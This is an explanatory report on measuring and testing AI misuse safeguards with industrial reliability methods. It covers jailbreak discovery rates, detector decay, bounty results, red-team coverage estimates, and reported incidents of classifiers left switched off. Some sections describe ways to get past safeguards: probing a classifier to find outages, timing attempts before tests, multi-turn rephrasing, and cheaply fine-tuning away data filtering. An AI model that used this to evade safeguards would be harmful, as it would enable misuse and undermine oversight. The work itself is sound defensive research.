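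A proof test for this kind of fault is simple. The tester uses every route by which people reach the model to send a request that the classifier should block, then checks that the classifier blocks and logs it. A monthly test would have ended the gap within about a month, provided the tester's list of routes was complete. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover the feedback platforms, so a test planned from that report would have missed them, much as the weekly tests at Macondo missed the emergency path.

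The fault also differed from wear in that it was present from the first deployment. The formula λτ/2 assumes that faults appear evenly through the interval. A fault introduced by a new installation or a changed setting stays hidden for the whole interval, so a check immediately after each change is more useful than one at a random date.

The barriers around a test environment can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models reached real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured the environment. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, so their isolation from the internet mattered more. A fourth incident, in January 2026, was not discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

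When someone finds a bypass, by contrast, the safeguard has not changed since it passed its test. Someone has learned how to use a flaw that was already there. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after deployment.

A more capable model can increase the risk without changing the safeguard or what people know about it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a safeguard as adding time to a harmful project, because the user has to spend hours evading it. The risk also depends on how many people try, how long they are willing to spend, how much the model improves their chances and how much damage they do if they succeed.

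Suppose an old model adds one percentage point to the chance of success for a user who gets past the safeguard, and a new model adds ten. To keep the added risk the same, the safeguard has to fail a tenth as often, a difference of one full SIL band. Red team results for the two models could still be identical. The nearest industrial equivalent is a tank that the operator refills with a more dangerous chemical. A proof test of the shutdown valve would not show that the valve is no longer good enough, so the operator has to redo the risk analysis.

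Downtime alone is therefore a poor measure of how serious a gap was. On the same feedback platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking biological classifiers. This gap was much shorter than the eleven-month one, but each failure during it could have done more harm.

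### Matching the terms

The table gives the AI counterpart of each term in two cases, a safeguard that is off and a bypass. It omits the case of a more capable model because that changes the PFDavg the safeguard has to achieve but none of the terms used to calculate PFDavg.

| Term | Safeguard off unnoticed | Bypass | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | The classifier does not run on some traffic | Somebody knows a way past that the developer does not | Good for a safeguard that is off; partial for a bypass, which affects only those who know it |
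| Demand | An attempt at misuse | An attempt at misuse | Partial: people make attempts on purpose and choose when |
| Proof test | A request that should be blocked, sent along every route | A red team exercise | Good for a safeguard that is off; partial for a bypass, because the team tries only some methods |
| Coverage | Share of disabling faults that the check can reveal | Share of usable bypasses that the team can find | Good if the list of routes is complete; weak for bypasses, which nobody can list |
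| Overhaul | Rebuilding the settings from a verified list | Retraining or replacing the safeguard | Weak for bypasses: the new version can have new flaws |
| λ | Rate at which changes disable the safeguard | Rate at which people discover bypasses | Partial for a safeguard that is off; weak for a bypass unless the search effort is steady |
| Repair time | Time to switch it back on | Response time | Good: the safeguard stays weak until the developer acts |

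### Old flaws and random discoveries

IEC 61508 would exclude most of this from the calculation, because it classes all software failures, and failures caused by human error, as systematic. The standard treats systematic failures separately because engineers can't predict their rates with reasonable accuracy, as they can for random hardware failures (quoted in Ladkin, 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*).

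Ladkin (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the standard deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures. Instead, it uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical measure of how suitable a component is for a safeguard with a given SIL. Under that rule, an AI safeguard's PFDavg could include server breakdowns but not flaws in its classifier.

Ladkin, who works on system safety at Bielefeld University, argues that statistics do have a place in the analysis of software. If a program fails on a particular input, he writes in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, it will always fail on that input, but the input may arrive at random. The first point is harder to apply to AI models, because many of them choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Their inputs may still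 arrive at random, as Ladkin describes.

The formula for a valve also applies to the discovery of bypasses, with λ now the rate at which people find them. Suppose 10,000 people are independently looking for a bypass, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one on any day. Somebody will find one about every 100 days on average, at unpredictable times, even though every flaw was in the classifier from the start. The probability of at least one discovery in 30 days is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26 per cent.

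λ is constant only if the number of searchers and their skill stay roughly the same. If the number of searchers doubles to 20,000, λ doubles too, whereas a valve does not fail more often because more people are looking at it. Clymer and colleagues expect a safeguard's effectiveness to change after release for this reason. Searchers also learn new techniques. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* notes that attacks have evolved to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses.

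The discoveries also have to be independent. A published bypass gives other people a starting point for variants, so several may appear within days of each other. And the developer has to learn of the discoveries, or at least estimate how many it has missed. If users don't report their bypasses, the estimated λ will be too low.

Finally, the safeguard has to stay the same long enough to be measured. Ladkin counts changed software as a new item, not a repaired one. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, so it would never have more than a day's experience with one version. Any λ it estimated would describe the whole process of patching and searching, and would be useful only while both continued in much the same way. Developers would need to measure real discovery rates to find out whether they are steady enough.

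### Unavailability and failure per demand

A classifier can also miss a harmful request when it is running normally and nobody has a reliable bypass. Ladkin's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* separates such misses from PFDavg because PFDavg is a share of time, whereas software that is ready to act has a constant probability p of failing at each demand, regardless of time. While the software is unavailable, every demand fails.

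Ladkin argues that the failures of working software contribute nothing to PFDavg, because demands occur at isolated moments that take up no share of the time. (A note in IEC 61508 does count a fixed probability of failure per demand towards PFDavg.) For a user of the result, both matter. If U is the share of time the safeguard is off, the chance that an attempt at a random moment gets through is:

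U + (1 − U) × p

Suppose a classifier misses 1 per cent of attempts (p = 0.01), and a mistake switches it off once every two years on average. With monthly checks, U is 0.021 and the total is 0.031. Weekly checks reduce the total to 0.015 and daily checks to 0.011. More frequent checks can't bring it below 0.01, because they only show whether the classifier is running, and reducing p takes a better classifier.

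Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability p is below 0.001. This holds only if the demands are independent, p stays constant, the tester detects every failure and the software starts each demand from the same state. A long conversation can meet the last condition if the tester counts the whole conversation as one demand.

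The hardest condition for AI safeguards to meet is that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate this with software that stops doing its critical job when one particular combination of inputs switches it into a hidden maintenance mode. The operating history looks excellent because it contains no such combination. If the combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the program will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

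A universal jailbreak works much like that combination, except that people search for it deliberately. A classifier may block 3,000 harmful requests in a row and still fail nearly every time for someone who knows how to disguise them. The safeguard is then effectively off for that person, although p is still small for everyone else. The hidden-fault model can describe a jailbreak because its discovery starts a period of unavailability that lasts until the developer closes the bypass.

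### When the attacker chooses the moment

PFDavg is already misleading when demands come only in winter, but the timing of frost doesn't depend on whether a valve has failed. A person can choose to act when a safeguard is more likely to have failed. Someone who knows the test dates can make an attempt just before a test, when PFD is highest. Someone who can tell whether the safeguard is working, for example by sending it a mild prohibited request every day, can wait until it isn't.

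The table shows the difference for a safeguard that fails once a year on average, assuming the developer repairs every fault as soon as a check finds it.

| Interval between checks | PFD at a random moment | PFD just before a check | Chance of at least one outage in a year | Longest possible outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.042 | 0.083 | 63% | 1 month |
| 1 week | 0.0096 | 0.019 | 63% | 1 week |
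| 1 day | 0.0014 | 0.0027 | 63% | 1 day |

More frequent checks make outages shorter but not rarer. An attacker who is willing to wait a year and needs only an hour has a probability of success closer to 63 per cent than to any of the PFD figures. Peak PFD is a better guide than average PFD when an attacker knows only the checking schedule. If the attacker can watch the safeguard, the number and length of the outages matter most.

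The length of an outage matters because some harmful projects take time. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and many such projects could take months. A one-day outage would help with only a small part of such a project, unless the user could collect all the necessary answers at once. If a user could cause large-scale harm within a few days, the one-month response time in their example would be too long. They leave such fast threats as an open question.

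Their calculation doesn't include attackers who wait for an outage. It spreads attempts evenly over the year, treats them as independent and assumes the release of a jailbreak doesn't change their rate or spacing. They accept that some assumptions in their risk model are false but think the false ones can all be made conservative. For attackers who wait, this could mean assuming every attempt planned for that year takes place during an outage.

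### One bypass, every copy

If 10,000 plants each have a shutdown valve, the valves fail one at a time. The users of an AI model typically all face the same classifier, so a published bypass works against every copy on the same day. The long-run average may be no different, but the harm comes in bursts. The copies also provide no independent evidence, so running a classifier on 750 servers produces one failure history rather than the 750 that separate devices would provide.

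The same problem limits what a second safeguard adds. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand counts protection layers as independent only if it can be shown that no common cause could disable both. An input classifier and an output classifier that the same team trained on similar examples will probably not meet that standard. If each misses 1 per cent of attempts independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of each classifier's misses are shared with the other, at least one in 1,000 does.

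Identical copies also have an advantage, since a developer can correct them all with one update. The owners of 10,000 valves with the same design fault would need years to replace them. Response time therefore affects the total harm from a published bypass much more than repair time affects the harm from most valve faults.

### Frequent attempts and unseen successes

AI safeguards face frequent attempts to get prohibited help. If an industrial safeguard faced demands that often, testing it would be nearly useless, because an accident would soon reveal any fault and the plant operator would repair it. But a user who gets prohibited help from a model has good reason to keep quiet, so the fault stays in place for the next user.

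Suppose the safeguard that fails once a year faces 100 attempts a year, spread evenly. If the first success revealed the fault, the Henley–Kumamoto equation would give about 0.98 successes a year with monthly checks and 0.62 with weekly ones. If successes go unnoticed, the expected number is the number of attempts multiplied by PFDavg, which is 4.2 a year with monthly checks and 0.96 with weekly ones. Unnoticed successes increase the risk while making the safeguard's record look better, and they make regular tests more valuable.

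Developers detect some misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Such a report covers only what the company identified, so it gives a lower limit on the number of successes. Developers therefore cannot meet Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that someone detect every failure in ordinary use, though a red team can come close because its members know when they have succeeded.

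If people regularly send prohibited requests along a route and the classifier blocks none for a week, the classifier is probably off. The feedback platforms carried hundreds of red team conversations that Anthropic's later search flagged as high risk, so a count of blocked requests there might have exposed the gap early. The count would have to come from a system that the setting that controls the classifier could not also switch off.

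### Models that learn during deployment

Revalidation means testing the same safeguard again, which requires it to have a fixed version. Most deployed language models have one because their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, stay constant between updates. A model that recalls a user's name from an earlier chat looks it up as text, without any change to its weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what would change if a model's weights adjusted with every conversation. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, most of them for legitimate reasons, and the assistant gradually learns to refuse less without anyone attacking it. It also learns about breaking into computers from the security researchers it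 works with, so a failure to refuse would do more harm.

By the time a red team finishes its report on a model that keeps learning during deployment, users are talking to a different version. A second exercise would test another version, so the results could not be pooled as if they came from one item. Continuous testing has another problem, because the model also learns from the tests and may come to behave more cautiously when it recognizes one.

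The initiative suggests drift bounds, which limit how far a model may change from the version evaluators tested before it must be evaluated again. The test interval would then depend on how much the model had changed rather than on elapsed time. Nobody has yet fully developed a way to set these bounds. The initiative also proposes keeping the components that provide the safety behaviour separate from those that learn. One such arrangement would put a classifier with fixed weights in front of a learning model. Testers could revalidate the classifier as before, but they would have to keep reassessing what the model behind it could do.

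In January 2026, the initiative wrote that learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models.

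## Measuring how fast AI safeguards lose effectiveness

To measure how fast an AI safeguard weakens, testers have to attack the same unchanged safeguard on at least two dates, with about the same effort each time. They also need to use the newest attacks on each date, because repeating last year's attacks would show no decline even if a new way past the safeguard had become widely known. Almost no published work meets these conditions. The closest is a study of a research detector, not a commercial product, and its attacks date from 2023.

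### A detector left unchanged for nine months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. The harmless messages are real messages to a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and websites such as Reddit and Discord. The other 3,000 simulate what users might have sent, using only 76 different jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random, half the time favouring those with the most votes, as a beginner might, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might.

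They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not retrain it. The detector is a small language model that sorts messages into jailbreaks and harmless ones. At first it missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks, and nine months later it missed 5.5 per cent, or about one in 18. In both cases the false alarm rate, the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, was 0.1 per cent. The rate has to be this low because harmless messages far outnumber jailbreaks. Even at this rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would block 1,000 of them by mistake.

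The miss rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month on average, but it may not have risen steadily. A steady rise would give an average miss rate of 2.9 per cent over the period. The detector's average was 4.2 per cent, which suggests that the rate rose quickly at first and then more slowly. But the 4.2 per cent is an average over ten training runs, with a margin of 2 percentage points either way, so a steady rise is also possible. The 5.5 per cent for the last month comes from a single run.

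### Retraining on its own labels

The researchers then tried retraining the detector every week on that week's messages, treating the current version's labels as correct. Over the whole period, this self-training cut missed jailbreaks from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with false alarms still at 0.1 per cent. Retraining on correct labels from people did no better.

Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly. Most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognize them, and it learned their wording before the next change. But when the detector misses an attack, it labels the attack harmless, and the next version learns the mistake. A detector that starts out weak therefore benefits much less. When it started with one week of correctly labelled messages instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.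 The table shows how many jailbreaks it missed at 0.3 per cent.

| Retraining interval | Missed, using its own labels | Missed, using correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| One month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Retraining the detector every two months on its own labels was no better than never retraining it. But when the detector started with a full month of correct labels, the versions retrained monthly and weekly both missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks in the last month of data. The right interval depended on how good the original detector was as well as how fast attacks changed.

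In proof-testing terms, self-training repairs the detector without testing it. The developer gets a new detector each week but no count of what it misses. Piet and colleagues could count the misses only because they already had the correct label for every message.

### Watching what the model does

Their second method detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and checks the answers. If they cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak.

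At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor missed 4.1 per cent of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. It missed 18.5 per cent of all jailbreaks, although those that produced no harmful answer matter less. The self-trained detector missed 0.2 per cent of all jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate.

But the monitor did much better than the self-trained detector against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tried two kinds of computer-generated attack that are not in the 2023 data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51 per cent of one kind and 79 per cent of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10 and 14 per cent. A detector that misses 0.3 per cent of familiar jailbreaks can therefore miss nearly nine in ten of a new kind as soon as it appears.

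The two methods also work well together. The monitor caught three-quarters of the jailbreaks that got past the detector and produced a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the monitor to find new attacks and then add examples of them to the detector's training data.

### Why the 2023 figures do not transfer to current systems

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't write jailbreaks to get past it. The attacks in the data changed because people were trying to get past the chatbots of 2023, and the detector lost accuracy as a side effect. The detector would probably have lost accuracy faster if attackers had been studying it. The simulation also relies on votes from one website, so it leaves out jailbreaks that people found and kept to themselves.

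All the attacks consist of a single message, but attackers now often work through a conversation, rephrasing a request after each refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how Cisco, a networking and security company, compared the two approaches on 15 commercial models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, single messages succeeded only a few per cent of the time and conversations nearly 25 per cent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from about 18 to 73 per cent. Conversations succeeded less often than single messages against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest conversation rate of all the models, at about 8 per cent. A single-message result therefore doesn't show even whether a model resists conversations better or worse than single messages.

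A model's settings also affect the success rate. Conversations succeeded 88 per cent of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. That is a difference of over 40 percentage points, whereas the 2023 detector lost about five points in nine months.

### Expert time to find a bypass

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards on leading developers' models by trying to bypass them. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbreaks produced prohibited answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

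The report also compares two models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an attack that worked on the first model for requests about biological misuse, because a suitable attack was already public. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed.

The comparison shows that developers can build much stronger safeguards, but it doesn't measure decay, because the two models had different safeguards. To measure decay, AISI would have had to repeat the timed attack on the second model six months later, with its safeguards unchanged. If somebody had published a working jailbreak in the meantime, the seven hours might have fallen to ten minutes. The first model's safeguards might likewise have taken an expert much longer to get past before the public attack existed.

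Expert time is also an imprecise measure, which Davies (2025) calls "pretty rough" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI. The team took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests, so no single figure describes that model's safeguards. Davies also says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. The team was probably more skilled when it spent seven hours on the second model than it had been six months earlier. If so, the 40-fold figure understates the improvement in safeguards.

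The number of hours an expert needs to find a bypass does not directly determine how soon someone will find it. A skilled person could find a seven-hour bypass in one working day, but it may stay undiscovered for a year if nobody with that skill tries. To estimate the calendar time, a developer would need to know how many such people are searching.

### Tests in 2026

AISI later got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request about computer attacks that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final version fixed the problem because the version it received had a configuration problem.

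According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's own documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, and AISI expected further searching to find similar ones. The tests were repeated, but OpenAI was repairing the safeguard in response to the results. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

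Other testers can get very different results from the same model. The non-profit research group FAR.AI built attacks by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
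| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found some for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. The two results are compatible because AISI's team invents new attacks while FAR.AI combined known ones, and because OpenAI had dealt with the attacks AISI reported before it released the model. A developer that knew only FAR.AI's result could easily overestimate how long its safeguard would hold against a more inventive attacker.

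FAR.AI's results also cover only one point in time, July 2026. Repeating its search later with newly published techniques added could measure decay if the four models and their safeguards stayed unchanged. Results from different testers would still be hard to combine without a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released a first version of such a scale for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

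*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that when Anthropic introduced its classifiers against biological and other weapons, it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to update the system rapidly. Frequent updates protect users, but they leave no fixed version whose decay can be measured. A developer could still measure decay while updating the live system by saving a copy of an old classifier and testing it against each month's new jailbreaks.

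### How often safeguards are found switched off

Safeguards that are off without anyone noticing need a different measure, the number of such faults per year. Anthropic has disclosed two, according to The Next Web: an eleven-month gap on its feedback platforms and a two-week gap involving Mythos Preview.

There were two known gaps between May 2025, when the classifiers went into service, and August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed the first gap. That is a rate of about 1.6 a year, but with only two events, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 5 a year. This range assumes that Anthropic has found every gap. Another developer could not use the rate as a value for λ, because it reflects one company's platforms and settings.

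Faults of this kind are also hard to find. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to identify the four incidents in which its test models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web. Other developers may have similar faults that they haven't found or disclosed, so a short list of known outages is weak evidence that outages are rare.

### Safeguards that somebody can train away

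Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify the models. A user can then leave out any safeguard that runs as a separate classifier. Data filtering is one safeguard that stays with the weights. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers can measure this safeguard's durability by how much further training, known as fine-tuning, it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

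*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is far more than it takes to undo most other safeguards on open models. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that undoing this kind of filtering would cost less than $100 in computing time.

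In October 2026, a team that includes several AISI researchers published experiments applying the same idea to models that analyse proteins. They trained models of several sizes with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering selectively weakened performance on viral proteins. On one prediction task, for example, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from increased size as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest. That estimate excludes the cost of obtaining suitable data and the skill to train a model, which a user would also need.

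AISI describes the filtering as effective and selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Durability here means the cost of undoing the safeguard, not how long it lasts. Somebody with the data and about $80 can undo the filtering on the day of release or five years later, so the result gives no decay rate. The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a later test could show that the risk had changed but could not restore the safeguard.

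### When each bypass can do more harm

The risk can also rise while the bypass rate stays the same if models become more capable. In AISI's tests of computer attack skills, the best models completed about 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent by late 2025.

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model to carry out an attack of apprentice difficulty, and the safeguard fails to stop 1 per cent of them. Ten people would get through each year. About one of them would get a working attack from the 2023 model, compared with about five from the 2025 model.

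Models have since become much more capable. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated attack (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The result therefore indicates what a user might be able to do after completely bypassing a model's safeguards, at least against a poorly defended target.

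### The range of decay rates

Only Piet and colleagues have measured a decline over time. They found that the share of jailbreaks missed by a small detector rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent in nine months. These were public, single-message jailbreaks from people who were not trying to evade the detector. Their tests with unfamiliar attacks show that a detector can also lose nearly all its effectiveness suddenly, but do not show how often such attacks appear.

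The evidence is insufficient to estimate even a range for how fast the safeguards on current commercial models lose effectiveness. Nobody appears to have published tests of the same unchanged safeguard on two dates, so there is no measured loss rate for calculating a test interval, as an engineer would for a valve. A developer that used a loss rate of 0.6 percentage points a month for a current classifier would be relying on a figure based on attacks from 2023 and on attackers who did not know the detector existed.

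## Estimating how much an AI safeguard test finds

Even a test on a single date is hard to interpret, because nobody can list the bypasses the red team might have missed. A developer can still estimate indirectly what share of the bypasses a test found, mainly by checking what later testers found in the same safeguard and how much separate teams' findings overlap.

### What each kind of test can reveal

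The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of known attacks. Because the attacks stay the same, a developer can run them after every update and see at once if a classifier is off or an old bypass works again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such a set to test classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical weapons. The 5,681 attacks relied on techniques that the team had not used to vary its training examples. The model refused over 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. In February 2025, participants in a public trial of similar classifiers found a universal jailbreak.

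A fixed test set cannot contain attacks that nobody has thought of. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) add in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up with a classifier that fits little beyond those tests.

The results also need a comparison with an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from human testers, 0.5 per cent got harmful answers past the input and output classifiers. But only about 16 per cent worked on a model with no safeguards, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to disguise them. The classifiers therefore let through about 3 per cent of the prompts that could have worked.

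In an adaptive test, people or programs change their attacks in response to how the safeguard behaves. Attackers who adapted to a published defence have typically found new ways past it, even when it had withstood earlier attacks. A program can try far more variations than a person, but the attacks it finds depend on the techniques it starts from. Sharma and colleagues, for example, automated their red teaming by giving a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asking it to write new ones. FAR.AI's search had the same limit because it combined published techniques.

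A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Participants have different habits from the developer's own team, and they attack whatever part of the service looks weakest. But a bounty can't reveal flaws that participants find and don't report. A lack of reports may only mean that few people tried hard, so the hours participants spent are as important as the number of flaws they reported.

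### A private bounty and a public trial

Before opening its classifiers to the public, Anthropic ran a two-month bounty programme through the bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine reports answered more than six.

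The public trial lasted a week and used eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day trial would have reported no success. Four participants got through all eight on the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

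The bounty and the public trial used different classifiers and questions, so they are not a clean before-and-after comparison. The version in the bounty also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product. Chance could also explain the difference in results. If people find universal jailbreaks at the public trial's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of testing will still find none 28 per cent of the time.

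Later exercises show more directly how much a bounty can miss. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, each attacked in turn by paid outsiders. They count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They don't give confidence intervals. The intervals in the table assume that discoveries are independent of each other.

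| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10–32 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1–32 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3–21 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1–28 | 0 |

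The falling rate suggests that the later versions are harder to bypass, but the intervals overlap. Even at the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal one vulnerability or none about 12 per cent of the time. After the second system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions still counts as high-risk, but participants had less reason to submit one.

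The bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version after 569,000 queries, but that result was misleading. Experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What no success in 3,000 attempts means

Ladkin and Littlewood's figure for 3,000 demands without a failure also applies to a red team whose 3,000 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit for p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes the result only 5 per cent likely:

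(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. The rule gives a limit of about 1 per cent after 300 attempts without a success and 0.01 per cent after 30,000.

The limit holds only for attacks like those the team tried. Suppose one real attempt in 100 uses a technique the team didn't know, and that technique works half the time. The safeguard then fails in 0.5 per cent of real attempts, which is five times the limit. More tests with the old techniques would not reveal this weakness, however many the team ran.

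Similar attempts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 techniques, and all versions of a technique succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 30 attempts, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent.

For adaptive testers, hours are a better measure than attempts, because one person may send thousands of failed queries while working towards a single bypass. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant rate per hour, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is 3/1,736, or about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Four people working full time would reach 580 hours in less than four weeks. Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on an estimate of this kind.

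### Comparing the findings of two teams

When a test finds bypasses, a second team can help estimate how many remain, based on how many of the bypasses it finds were already found by the first. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose two independent teams attack the same version of a safeguard. The first finds 12 bypasses, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all bypasses. Its 10 would then be half of the total:

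estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different bypasses, or 80 per cent of the estimated total. The first team alone found 60 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap between the teams' findings, as the table shows with their totals held at 12 and 10.

| Bypasses in common | Estimated total | Found by the two teams together | Estimated joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
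| 4 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 93% |

The formula overestimates coverage when the two teams think alike. Suppose a safeguard has 40 bypasses, and 20 of them depend on techniques that neither team knows. Among the other 20, one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, so together they find 16. The formula still gives a total of 20 bypasses and a joint coverage of 80 per cent, but the true coverage is 40 per cent. In the two-term formula for PFDavg, the 20 bypasses that neither team can find would count as residual faults, which further tests by the same teams would not reduce.

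Differences in difficulty bias the estimate in the same direction, because both teams find the easy bypasses and miss the hard ones. Some targets are much harder than others. In Anthropic's first bounty, over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

If the teams divide the work, the formula will instead overestimate the total, because a team that tries only role-play and a team that tries only ciphers will have few findings in common. The same happens if the developer fixes the first team's bypasses before the second team starts. This is a practical problem because developers usually want to fix what testers find. Anthropic says that US and British government testers each examined several versions of its classifiers, and OpenAI describes its work with AISI as continuous improvement that isn't tied to a particular launch.

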